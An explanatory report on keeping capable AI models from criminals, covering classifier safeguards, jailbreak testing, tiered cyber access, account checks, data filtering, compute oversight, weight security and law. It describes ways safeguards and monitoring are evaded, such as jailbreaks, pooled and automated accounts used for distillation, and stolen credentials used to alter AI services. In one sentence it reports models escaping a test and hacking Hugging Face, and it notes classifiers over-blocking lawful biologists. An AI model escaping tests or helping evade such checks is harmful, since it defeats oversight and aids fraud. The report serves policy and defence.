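On 9 June Anthropic released a similar model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strict safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 went to approved defenders with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic relies mainly on classifiers, separate AI systems that detect attempts at distillation and requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. When a classifier triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. The company also keeps all traffic for 30 days, because some attacks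 only become visible across many requests.

Anthropic says outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would open up a whole class of harmful requests, and found none. The AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic doubts that anyone can rule out such jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and difficult enough for its staff to notice. Complaints on criminal forums that jailbreaks are scarce and short-lived suggest that safeguards make misuse harder.

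The restrictions also affect lawful users. The classifiers triggered in a little under 5% of sessions. If one session in 10,000 were malicious, a 5% rate would mean that 500 of those 10,000 sessions triggered a classifier, and at least 499 of the 500 would be innocent. Most people lose little when a slightly weaker model answers instead, but biologists couldn't use the new model for most of their work.

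Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off every user worldwide. Most did not regain access until 1 July.

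Anthropic then found that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that all the models it tested could write the same demonstration. It trained a new classifier that stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. With Amazon, Google and others, it also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. The draft scale rates how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily people can find it. If the government had been using such a scale in June, Amazon's discovery would presumably have scored low for what it added to existing tools, and the shutdown might not have happened.

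OpenAI had already adopted a similar system. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access. In one example, a user asks for a program that demonstrates a published security flaw. The ordinary model declines, while the version for vetted defenders writes the program for use on a test machine. Only the most permissive version, for specialists authorised to attack a system, will try the program on a live one. OpenAI meant that version to be less likely to refuse than the others, but not much more skilled.

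By August OpenAI had divided its approved users into "Blue" and "Red" tiers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. In November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which it says is more capable. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the limits a researcher sets, which guards against an approved user's mistakes more than against a thief.

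### Checking the customer

These arrangements depend on telling a defender from a criminal who claims to be one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the checks the company has used since October 2026:

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
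| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems to test them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but running late |
| Specialized | The same for power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm with no recognised accreditation needs a registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and a report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. A gang could set up a front company that met these conditions, but it would have to plan a year ahead and give names to a company that keeps records.

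Criminals could more easily steal an approved customer's password. Anthropic therefore requires applicants to replace their access keys every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop accepting long-lived keys even at the lowest level. For the higher levels, it also asks organisations to run background checks on staff and use devices they control.

The burden falls mostly on people who are good at security but have little paperwork. A self-taught researcher can't get past the first level, however skilled they are. Someone who finds flaws under a pseudonym, as many have done, must now tell an AI company who they are.

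### Accounts in bulk

Ordinary accounts require much less proof, and banning one does little if the user can easily open another. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers who had automated the whole process of opening and cancelling paid accounts with AI companies, including the CAPTCHA and the text-message check. They used free trials to get much of the service for nothing. Others ran software that pools accounts from several companies and spreads requests among them, so a company monitoring one account sees only a fragment of its user's activity.

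The groups Google named have links to China and are not ordinary criminals, but much of the software they used was freely available. Attackers now get past CAPTCHAs to obtain AI accounts, as spammers once did to obtain e-mail accounts. Current models can solve most ordinary CAPTCHAs, so an attacker with one AI account can use it to help open more.

Developers can distil a model without using any single account heavily. Chinese companies allegedly distilled Claude through 24,000 accounts, which exchanged roughly 700 messages each. At a dollar per thousand CAPTCHAs, hiring workers to solve one for every account would have cost $24.

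Checks by telephone cost more to defeat. Researchers at the University of Cambridge tracked the market in fake phone verification for a year to July 2025. The average price was about 26 cents with an American number and $4.93 with a Japanese one, partly because SIM cards' prices and the rules for buying them differ. For 24,000 accounts, that comes to about $6,200 or $118,000. Only the higher sum would stop a small gang, and neither would stop a well-funded company. A government can therefore make AI accounts more expensive for criminals by changing its rules for buying SIM cards.

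Bans disrupt people who rely on one account, as AkiraBot's operators did. But totals are a poor measure of success. OpenAI's roughly 40 networks can't be compared with Anthropic's 24,000 accounts, because one network can contain thousands of accounts. Google suggests checking network traffic for signs of the pooling services, which would let a company close many accounts at once.

### Proof of personhood

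In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, then at OpenAI, and 31 co-authors proposed that websites replace CAPTCHAs, which test what a visitor can do, with proof that a real person once registered offline. They reasoned that AI would learn to do anything a person can do on a screen, but that it couldn't appear in person or break modern cryptography.

An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that somebody is a real person who has not registered before, and puts a credential on their phone. When a website requires proof of the credential, the phone uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This confirms that the visitor holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is. The phone also produces a code that is the same each time the person returns to that website but different on every other website.

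The code lets a website enforce a ban, because the banned person can't return as a new user. Websites can't use the code to combine what they know about the person, and Adler and colleagues want this to hold even if the websites and the issuer conspire.

Under this system, an attacker would need 24,000 people to open 24,000 accounts. If each rented out a credential for $20, the attacker would pay $480,000 instead of $24. Adler and colleagues also want several competing issuers, so that none has too much power, but a person could then collect a credential from each. With five issuers, the attacker would need only 4,800 people.

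A credential proves that an account belongs to a real person, but not that this person is the one using it. People who are short of money may rent out their credentials, and the bosses of scam compounds could take those of their trafficked workers. Credentials also wouldn't stop fraud that real people commit from their own accounts.

The largest system in use is World, co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. A metal sphere photographs a person's eyes, and a computer checks the iris pattern against earlier registrations. World had verified about 12 million people by the time it opened in the United States in May 2025. Its critics point out that Altman is selling a solution to a problem that OpenAI helped create.

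Several countries have restricted World's iris scanning. Spain's data protection agency ordered World to stop collecting data in March 2024, Brazil's barred it from paying people for scans in January 2025, and a Kenyan court ordered it in May 2025 to delete the data it had gathered there. If iris data is stolen, people can't change their irises as they would a password. World says it deletes the images and splits the resulting codes among several parties.

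By the end of 2026, European Union member states have to offer citizens a digital identity wallet that they can use to prove single facts, such as their age. In 2024 a group of cryptographers warned that the planned design would let organisations link different uses of the same wallet, which Adler and colleagues wanted to prevent.

Even with perfect cryptography, if most websites demanded a credential, people without one would lose access to much of the internet, and whoever issued credentials could refuse them to dissidents. A reverse Turing test wastes a few seconds of everyone's time but doesn't require registering with an authority. AI companies seem to prefer identity documents for accounts, at least for risky work, because they want to know who a customer is, not just that the customer exists.

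### Removing dangerous material from training

None of these checks works on a model that people can download. Its developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can undo that training cheaply. A model that never learned dangerous information is harder to misuse, because an attacker has to teach it that information first.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biological weapons as the dangerous subject. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For some models, they first removed documents that might help someone make such a weapon. They used a list of suspicious terms to find candidates, and in some versions they then used a small language model to select which to discard. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing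 used in training.

The filtered models scored little better than chance on questions about the subject, but did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with earlier protections could withstand. That is only about 1/1,800 of the original training data, so an attacker would still do far less work than the original developer, but most criminals couldn't assemble that much specialist text.

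The protection had a large gap. The filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers included it in a question, so a model with a search engine might get round the filter by looking it up. The models were also small, and a much more capable one might work out some of what the filter had removed.

Hacking ability is harder to remove from a model than knowledge of biology. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws to its general strength in programming and reasoning, which customers want. In October 2026 Moonshot tried to limit hacking ability in its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping that general strength. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the exercises the model practised on, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays a story that Reuters also published in English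 as *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026).

The filter lowered the model's score on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), so the filter removed about a sixth of what would have been a 57.5-point gain. It also doubled the model's failure rate, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, at least one of two would succeed 96% of the time.

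The filter may have done so little partly because Moonshot applied it late in training. The new model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in the later stage of training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Whatever Kimi K3 learned about hacking in the first stage probably stayed in the weights. Moonshot mainly withheld practice at hacking, and a group with the weights, some chips and competent staff could provide that practice itself.

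Moonshot deserves credit for publishing an unflattering number, though it had not always been so careful. The Decoder reported that when British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, they found it well behind the leading American models at hacking, but its safeguards didn't block attempts to write attacks. Filtering mostly disadvantages defenders who use open-weight models to test their own systems. It leaves them with a slightly worse tool, though they are also the people best able to train the hacking skills back in.

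### The dispute over open weights

If filtering is only partly effective, should developers publish the weights of very capable models at all? *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues for assessing the marginal risk of open models, meaning the extra harm that openness makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools.

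To measure how much risk an open model adds, a researcher should identify the threat, then establish how much of this harm already happens and how well existing defences work. The researcher should then show what the model adds, ask how easily people could defend against the addition, and state the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies against these six steps and found that most had skipped some. Many showed that a model could give dangerous information but did not check whether that information was already on the internet. One of the most complete studies concerned sexual images of children, a problem that open image models had clearly made worse.

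By this standard, fraud gives little reason to restrict open language models. Criminals could write convincing messages before these models existed, and filters and banks stop many frauds however well the messages are written. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used similar reasoning when it advised against restricting open weights for now and recommended watching for evidence of danger.

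The marginal risk from each model release can stay small while the total risk grows. If each of ten new models makes attackers 10% more productive than the one before, they will get 2.6 times as much done after the tenth. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would raise the limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks. Under that standard, each open model could still be as dangerous as the most dangerous existing model.

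The argument therefore depends on what an open model is compared with. Mythos Preview existed in April 2026, but almost no criminal could use it. An open model of equal skill would have greatly increased what criminals could do, even though it would not have raised the limit of what AI can do. A fair measure of marginal risk would compare the open model with what criminals can actually get, taking into account the safeguards on it.

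Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible, as Kapoor and colleagues accept. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide when the government objected, and later brought it back with a better filter. Moonshot couldn't withdraw Kimi K3 in the same way, because anyone can copy its 1.4 terabytes of weights and run them on machines with no internet connection, as Forkast notes. This is a reason to require more evidence of safety before releasing an open model than a closed one, especially for a skill as general as exploiting software.

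Supporters of open weights reply that defenders need the models too. Moonshot argues that published weights let more organisations check their own software. Hospitals and small firms can do so without applying for access or sending their code to another company. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* treats the danger of open models as a "story" told by a few laboratories whose closed products are presented as the defence. Those laboratories have a commercial interest, but so does Moonshot, which attracts customers by giving its weights away.

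The strongest argument for openness is that restricting access gives AI companies power over other firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations spending two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview. Security firms used to compete on talent and data, but now an AI company can also give one of them a better tool than its rivals have. Anthropic and OpenAI decide who gets access to models they profit from.

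The American government has gained power as well. It approves the organisations that get the strongest models and helps review applications for Anthropic's highest level of access. For more than two weeks in June, its order left users in every other country without a model they were paying for. A bank in Brazil that relied on Mythos to protect itself would have had good reason to want an open-weight model, even a weaker one. Keeping strong models from criminals in this way requires everyone else to trust a few companies and one government to treat them fairly.

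A developer could also delay publishing a model's weights. When Moonshot began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service in late October, it promised to release the weights by 4 November, less than two weeks later. If it had waited six months before releasing them, defenders could have used the hosted model to find and fix flaws while Moonshot watched for misuse. However, the developer would lose some of its advantage over rivals, and the delay would protect nobody if another company published an equally capable model in the meantime.

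## Limiting the means to build or steal a model

A group needs chips, money and skilled people to train its own model, or a way into a laboratory to steal one. Others can make each of these harder to get. Governments have proposed many more such measures than they have put into force, and most of those in force apply to companies that identify themselves.

### Checking who rents the computers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power for AI to check who their customers are, as banks must before opening an account. Once a customer's total use approached a threshold, the supplier would have to find out who owned the customer's company, keep records and report suspicious cases, such as a customer whose funding had no clear source. The supplier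 wouldn't need to see any code or data, because it bills by the chip-hour and can work out the number of operations from that.

Egan and Heim suggested starting with a threshold at the level of GPT-4, which reportedly cost $50 million to train. Suppliers would get warnings when a customer reached, say, 50% and 80% of that threshold. They would probably notice an order that large anyway, because a customer who wants thousands of connected chips normally has to negotiate with a sales team, which wants to be sure of getting paid.

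A run of 10²⁶ operations would be nearly five times the threshold and very hard to miss, but smaller runs would be easier to miss. By Epoch AI's estimates, the final run for Kimi K2.5 took only 28% as many operations as GPT-4, too few to set off even the first warning. Egan and Heim point out that a developer may use two to four times as much computing in total as in the final run. That would put Kimi K2.5 at 55–110% of the threshold, if Moonshot had bought all the computing from one supplier. A $10,000 fine-tuning job would reach about 0.03% of the threshold.

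The LessWrong writer backslashN took Anthropic's disclosure about its training runs as bad news for plans that rely on monitoring computing power. One such plan, Plan A, would let developers publish their methods because governments would be watching every cluster of chips large enough to use them. If leading models need fewer operations than the planners assumed, some unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to use those methods.

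Customers can also avoid the threshold by splitting up their work. Some people do this with bank transactions, because American banks have to report those of more than $10,000 in a day. An AI developer would find it hard to split a single training run but could easily spread its experiments over several suppliers. The suppliers could catch this by comparing customer lists, if competition law allowed it. Customers could also use shell companies to hide who they are. Egan and Heim hoped that a new American rule requiring companies to disclose their owners would help, but the US Treasury dropped that requirement for American companies in March 2025.

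In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule for cloud companies. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Some commenters on an earlier notice thought malicious hackers knew enough to avoid identity checks, and most commenters expected the rules to burden the cloud companies. A gang with an American front company wouldn't have counted as a foreign customer.

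*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, lists the rule as not enacted. The rule's section on training runs was based on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Its identity checks were based on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could still revive them. Without the rule, American cloud companies have no general duty to find out who is renting their chips.

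### The remote access rule and privately owned chips

A different rule on remote computing took effect on 19 November 2026, but its main target is China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a lot of computing to companies based in countries under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from renting in a third country the chips they can't import.

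The threshold is low, at 12 million units on the government's measure of processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the speed assumed for the $139 million training run, those chips would take more than seven months to do Kimi K2.5's final run and over ten years to do 10²⁶ operations. So the rule could apply to a fairly modest project, but only if the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in a listed country. Myanmar, where some of the scam compounds are, is listed, but a syndicate can register a company somewhere else.

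Checks on rented computers also give criminals a reason to buy their own. Europol reports that some fraud networks have stopped using commercial hosting and set up their own equipment, which lets them avoid identity checks and makes it harder for the police to find and seize evidence. This equipment consists of hosting servers rather than AI chips, so it shows that criminals will pay to escape checks, but not that they would build a secret data centre. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the 16 H100s needed to run a model like Ergo would cost $480,000, which a successful ransomware gang could afford. The 29,000 H100s needed for a frontier training run would cost $870 million.

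Secret purchases are possible somewhere between those two sizes. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in breach of export controls. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, enough to complete 10²⁶ operations in a year and a half. The smugglers were supplying buyers in China, and a gang would have to keep its chips running undetected for that long. But there is no global licensing system to block such purchases. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported in March that the Commerce Department had withdrawn a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country. The November rule adds licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because of the risk that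 buyers there will pass chips on.

### Guarding the weights

Checks on computing power do little to prevent theft, because a thief doesn't need to train the model. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes an American rule of January 2025 that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the control on weights. The removal makes little difference to crime, because criminals who steal weights would ignore a licence requirement.

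Protection against theft depends mainly on the laboratories. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which identifies 38 ways to attack a company and steal its model. It sets out five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker than the one before.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Their resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
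| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' agencies on routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

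Level 3 is therefore the standard for stopping a criminal group, and levels 4 and 5 are for stopping states. The richest scam syndicates don't fit this scheme well, because they could easily spend more than $1 million on a break-in but would struggle to hire a hundred specialists as good as a state's. A laboratory that wanted to keep out North Korea's hackers would need at least level 4. RAND thought that no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

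In May 2025 Anthropic said it had implemented a security standard meant to stop most non-state attackers, including organised crime groups, from stealing the weights of its strongest model. The standard is close to RAND's level 3, except that it excludes sophisticated insiders. It also excludes the most capable state attackers. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels. Its 2025 versions recommended level 2 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks and higher levels for those that could automate AI research, but outsiders can't tell from these recommendations what security the company has achieved. OpenAI requires stronger security for its more dangerous models but doesn't tie it to a RAND level.

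One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which slows theft because the files are so large. If the limit were ten million bits a second, thieves would need 13 days to copy a model of 1.4 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3, and staff would have time to notice. The limit works against insiders as well as hackers. It doesn't protect copies kept elsewhere, and people reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's employee, which shows that a laboratory's partners can be a weak point.

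### Laws for declared developers

Three laws now require, or soon will require, developers of the most capable models to manage the risk of theft and misuse.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties on security and misuse | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, or others the European Commission designates | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect models and equipment, report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to impose fines a year later |
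| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and securing unreleased weights, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers as SB 53 | Similar plans, with incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

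Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Companies that follow the voluntary code of practice under the EU Act state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including non-state attackers and insiders. SB 53, as enacted, treats the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result, so a gang could steal a model and use it for fraud without the developer having to report the theft.

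*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how industry lobbying weakened SB 53. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a model it covered, much as Egan and Heim had proposed. SB 53 has no such requirement.

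California's AI safety law, SB 53, didn't cover a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though OpenAI was well known (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Sam McCandlish of Anthropic blames the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the gap, IT之家 reports. Since June Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most other companies'.

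At $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. The lower threshold would therefore cover many more developers. But Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, which puts them below both thresholds.

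Even a very low threshold would do little about a hidden developer, because a regulator can enforce these duties only against someone it can find. A gang that already risks prison for fraud also won't worry about a fine for failing to publish a safety plan. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. The laws can still make crime harder indirectly by pushing the laboratories to guard the models that a gang might steal.

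### Prosecutions and lawsuits

Criminal law applies to people whether or not they have declared themselves. Breaking into a laboratory's computers is a crime in most countries, and insiders who take trade secrets can also be prosecuted, as the conviction of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding shows. In Britain it has been an offence since 2008 to make or supply a program intended for computer crime. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave a man a suspended prison sentence for creating malicious software with the help of generative AI. But training a capable general-purpose model is usually lawful, so prosecutors would have to prove what its makers intended to use it for.

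Companies can act without waiting for the police. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, accusing them of computer fraud, racketeering and breaking copyright law by getting round technical protections. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls their network Storm-2139. Members used stolen customer credentials to get into AI services, altered what the services would do, and resold access with instructions for making illicit images, including sexual images of celebrities who hadn't consented. Some members created the tools, others supplied them, and the rest were customers. None of them had the model's weights, which stayed on Microsoft's computers.

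Within about three weeks, a judge authorised Microsoft to seize a website the network relied on, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* of February 2025 named four people and left seven defendants unidentified. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025) says the named developers were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

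The seizure started a quarrel among the members. CISO2CISO reports that they speculated about who had been exposed, and that personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers were passed around. Some suspected members wrote to the lawyers, blaming each other. Law360's page for the case shows no final judgment, and an American court would find it hard to make a defendant in Iran pay damages.

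Microsoft's lawsuit was worthwhile even if it never collects any money, because the company quickly disrupted the service and identified some of its developers. It could do so because the network depended on a website that an American court could seize and on accounts that Microsoft could close. A group running downloaded weights on its own machines would not need such a website or accounts.

### Money and people

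The three banks that Levchenko and colleagues identified were once a similar weak point for spammers. Defenders could hurt the whole trade by buying something, tracing the payment and complaining to the card company. They didn't have to understand the spammers' software or stop anyone from obtaining it.

Sellers of criminal AI services can avoid banks by taking cryptocurrency. Europol describes criminals moving money rapidly between cryptocurrencies, using coins designed to hide transactions, and paying "mixers" to combine many people's money so that nobody can trace it. One mixer, Cryptomixer, had handled more than €1.3 billion in bitcoin since 2016, and police seized just over €25 million, about 2% of that, when they shut it down in November 2025. Investigators have a better chance at the exchanges, prepaid cards and cash desks where criminals turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money.

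Payment checks matter more for larger purchases. Someone renting a server for an afternoon needs very little clean money, but a group ordering $139 million worth of computing has to explain the source of its money to the supplier and at least one bank. Confiscating nine-tenths of a group's money would also delay the day it could afford to train a given model by ln(10)/ln(6), or about 1.3 years, if the cost of training that model falls sixfold a year.

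Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274 billion in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime. But financial checks already exist, so using them against one more kind of criminal costs relatively little. A new system for chips would need its own laws, inspectors and international agreements. It would probably need serious penalties too, since American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000.

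A secret project also needs people who keep quiet. Egan and Heim suggest paying rewards to employees who report that a cloud company is breaking the rules, and a government could offer the same to a gang's engineers. Suppose, for illustration, that each engineer has a 2% chance a year of going to the police, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 64% with 50 engineers, but less than 10% with five. If AI takes over more of the engineering, a gang will need fewer people, and informers will offer less protection.

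### Older proposals

Researchers discussed how to stop dangerous AI projects well before anyone proposed checks on cloud customers. Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted the ideas into three groups: actions by society, external constraints on an AI's behaviour, and designs that make the AI itself safe. The second and third groups, which include confining an AI or giving it deliberate weaknesses, work only if the developer chooses to use them. A criminal who wanted a harmful system would not, so only actions by society are much use against criminals.

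Sotala and Yampolskiy considered regulation one of the most promising approaches for the medium term. The proposals they reviewed include boards to vet research, support for safer kinds of AI so that they are developed first, and international mass surveillance to find hidden projects. Mass surveillance is ethically objectionable and would meet strong political resistance. It might also be unnecessary, because advanced research tends to need large investments that less intrusive monitoring could detect. Egan and Heim's scheme relies on the same assumption, which becomes less reliable as training gets cheaper.

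Other proposals were to ban the technology or restrict the hardware it needs. Governments and companies have strong military and commercial reasons to break such a ban, and a country that obeyed it could fall behind one that didn't. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested building an "AI nanny", a system powerful enough to watch the world and hold back anything more advanced until people understood it better. Somebody would have to build that system safely before any criminal built a rival, and criminals would have a strong motive to steal it.

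### Which routes remain open

The measures in force are strongest against the most expensive ways of getting a model.

| Route | What stands in the way in December 2026 | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Training at about 10²⁶ operations | Suppliers' own checks on large orders, chip export controls, payment checks, informers | A slow run on smuggled chips |
| Training a smaller model | Payment checks and the cost of skilled staff | Renting through a front company, or buying chips |
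| Downloading an open-weight model and fine-tuning it | Nothing, once the weights are public, except any filtering the developer did beforehand | Almost everything |
| Distillation | AI companies' account checks, monitoring and bans | Spreading requests over many accounts |
| Stealing weights | Laboratories' security, the laws that require it, criminal law | Dishonest insiders, careless partners, attackers with a state's resources |
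| Stealing access or computing power | Account holders' and cloud companies' monitoring, lawsuits, criminal law | Use until somebody notices |

The 2024 cloud rule would have strengthened only the first two rows, and mainly the first. Better security at the laboratories would help prevent theft, but it would not stop a group willing to use a model three to seven months behind the best ones on sale. Such a group can download the weights today and run them on computers that nobody has to check. To prevent this, governments would have to stop developers from publishing such models. The best open-weight models come from China, so an American or European ban would not be enough, and even a worldwide ban would leave existing copies in circulation.
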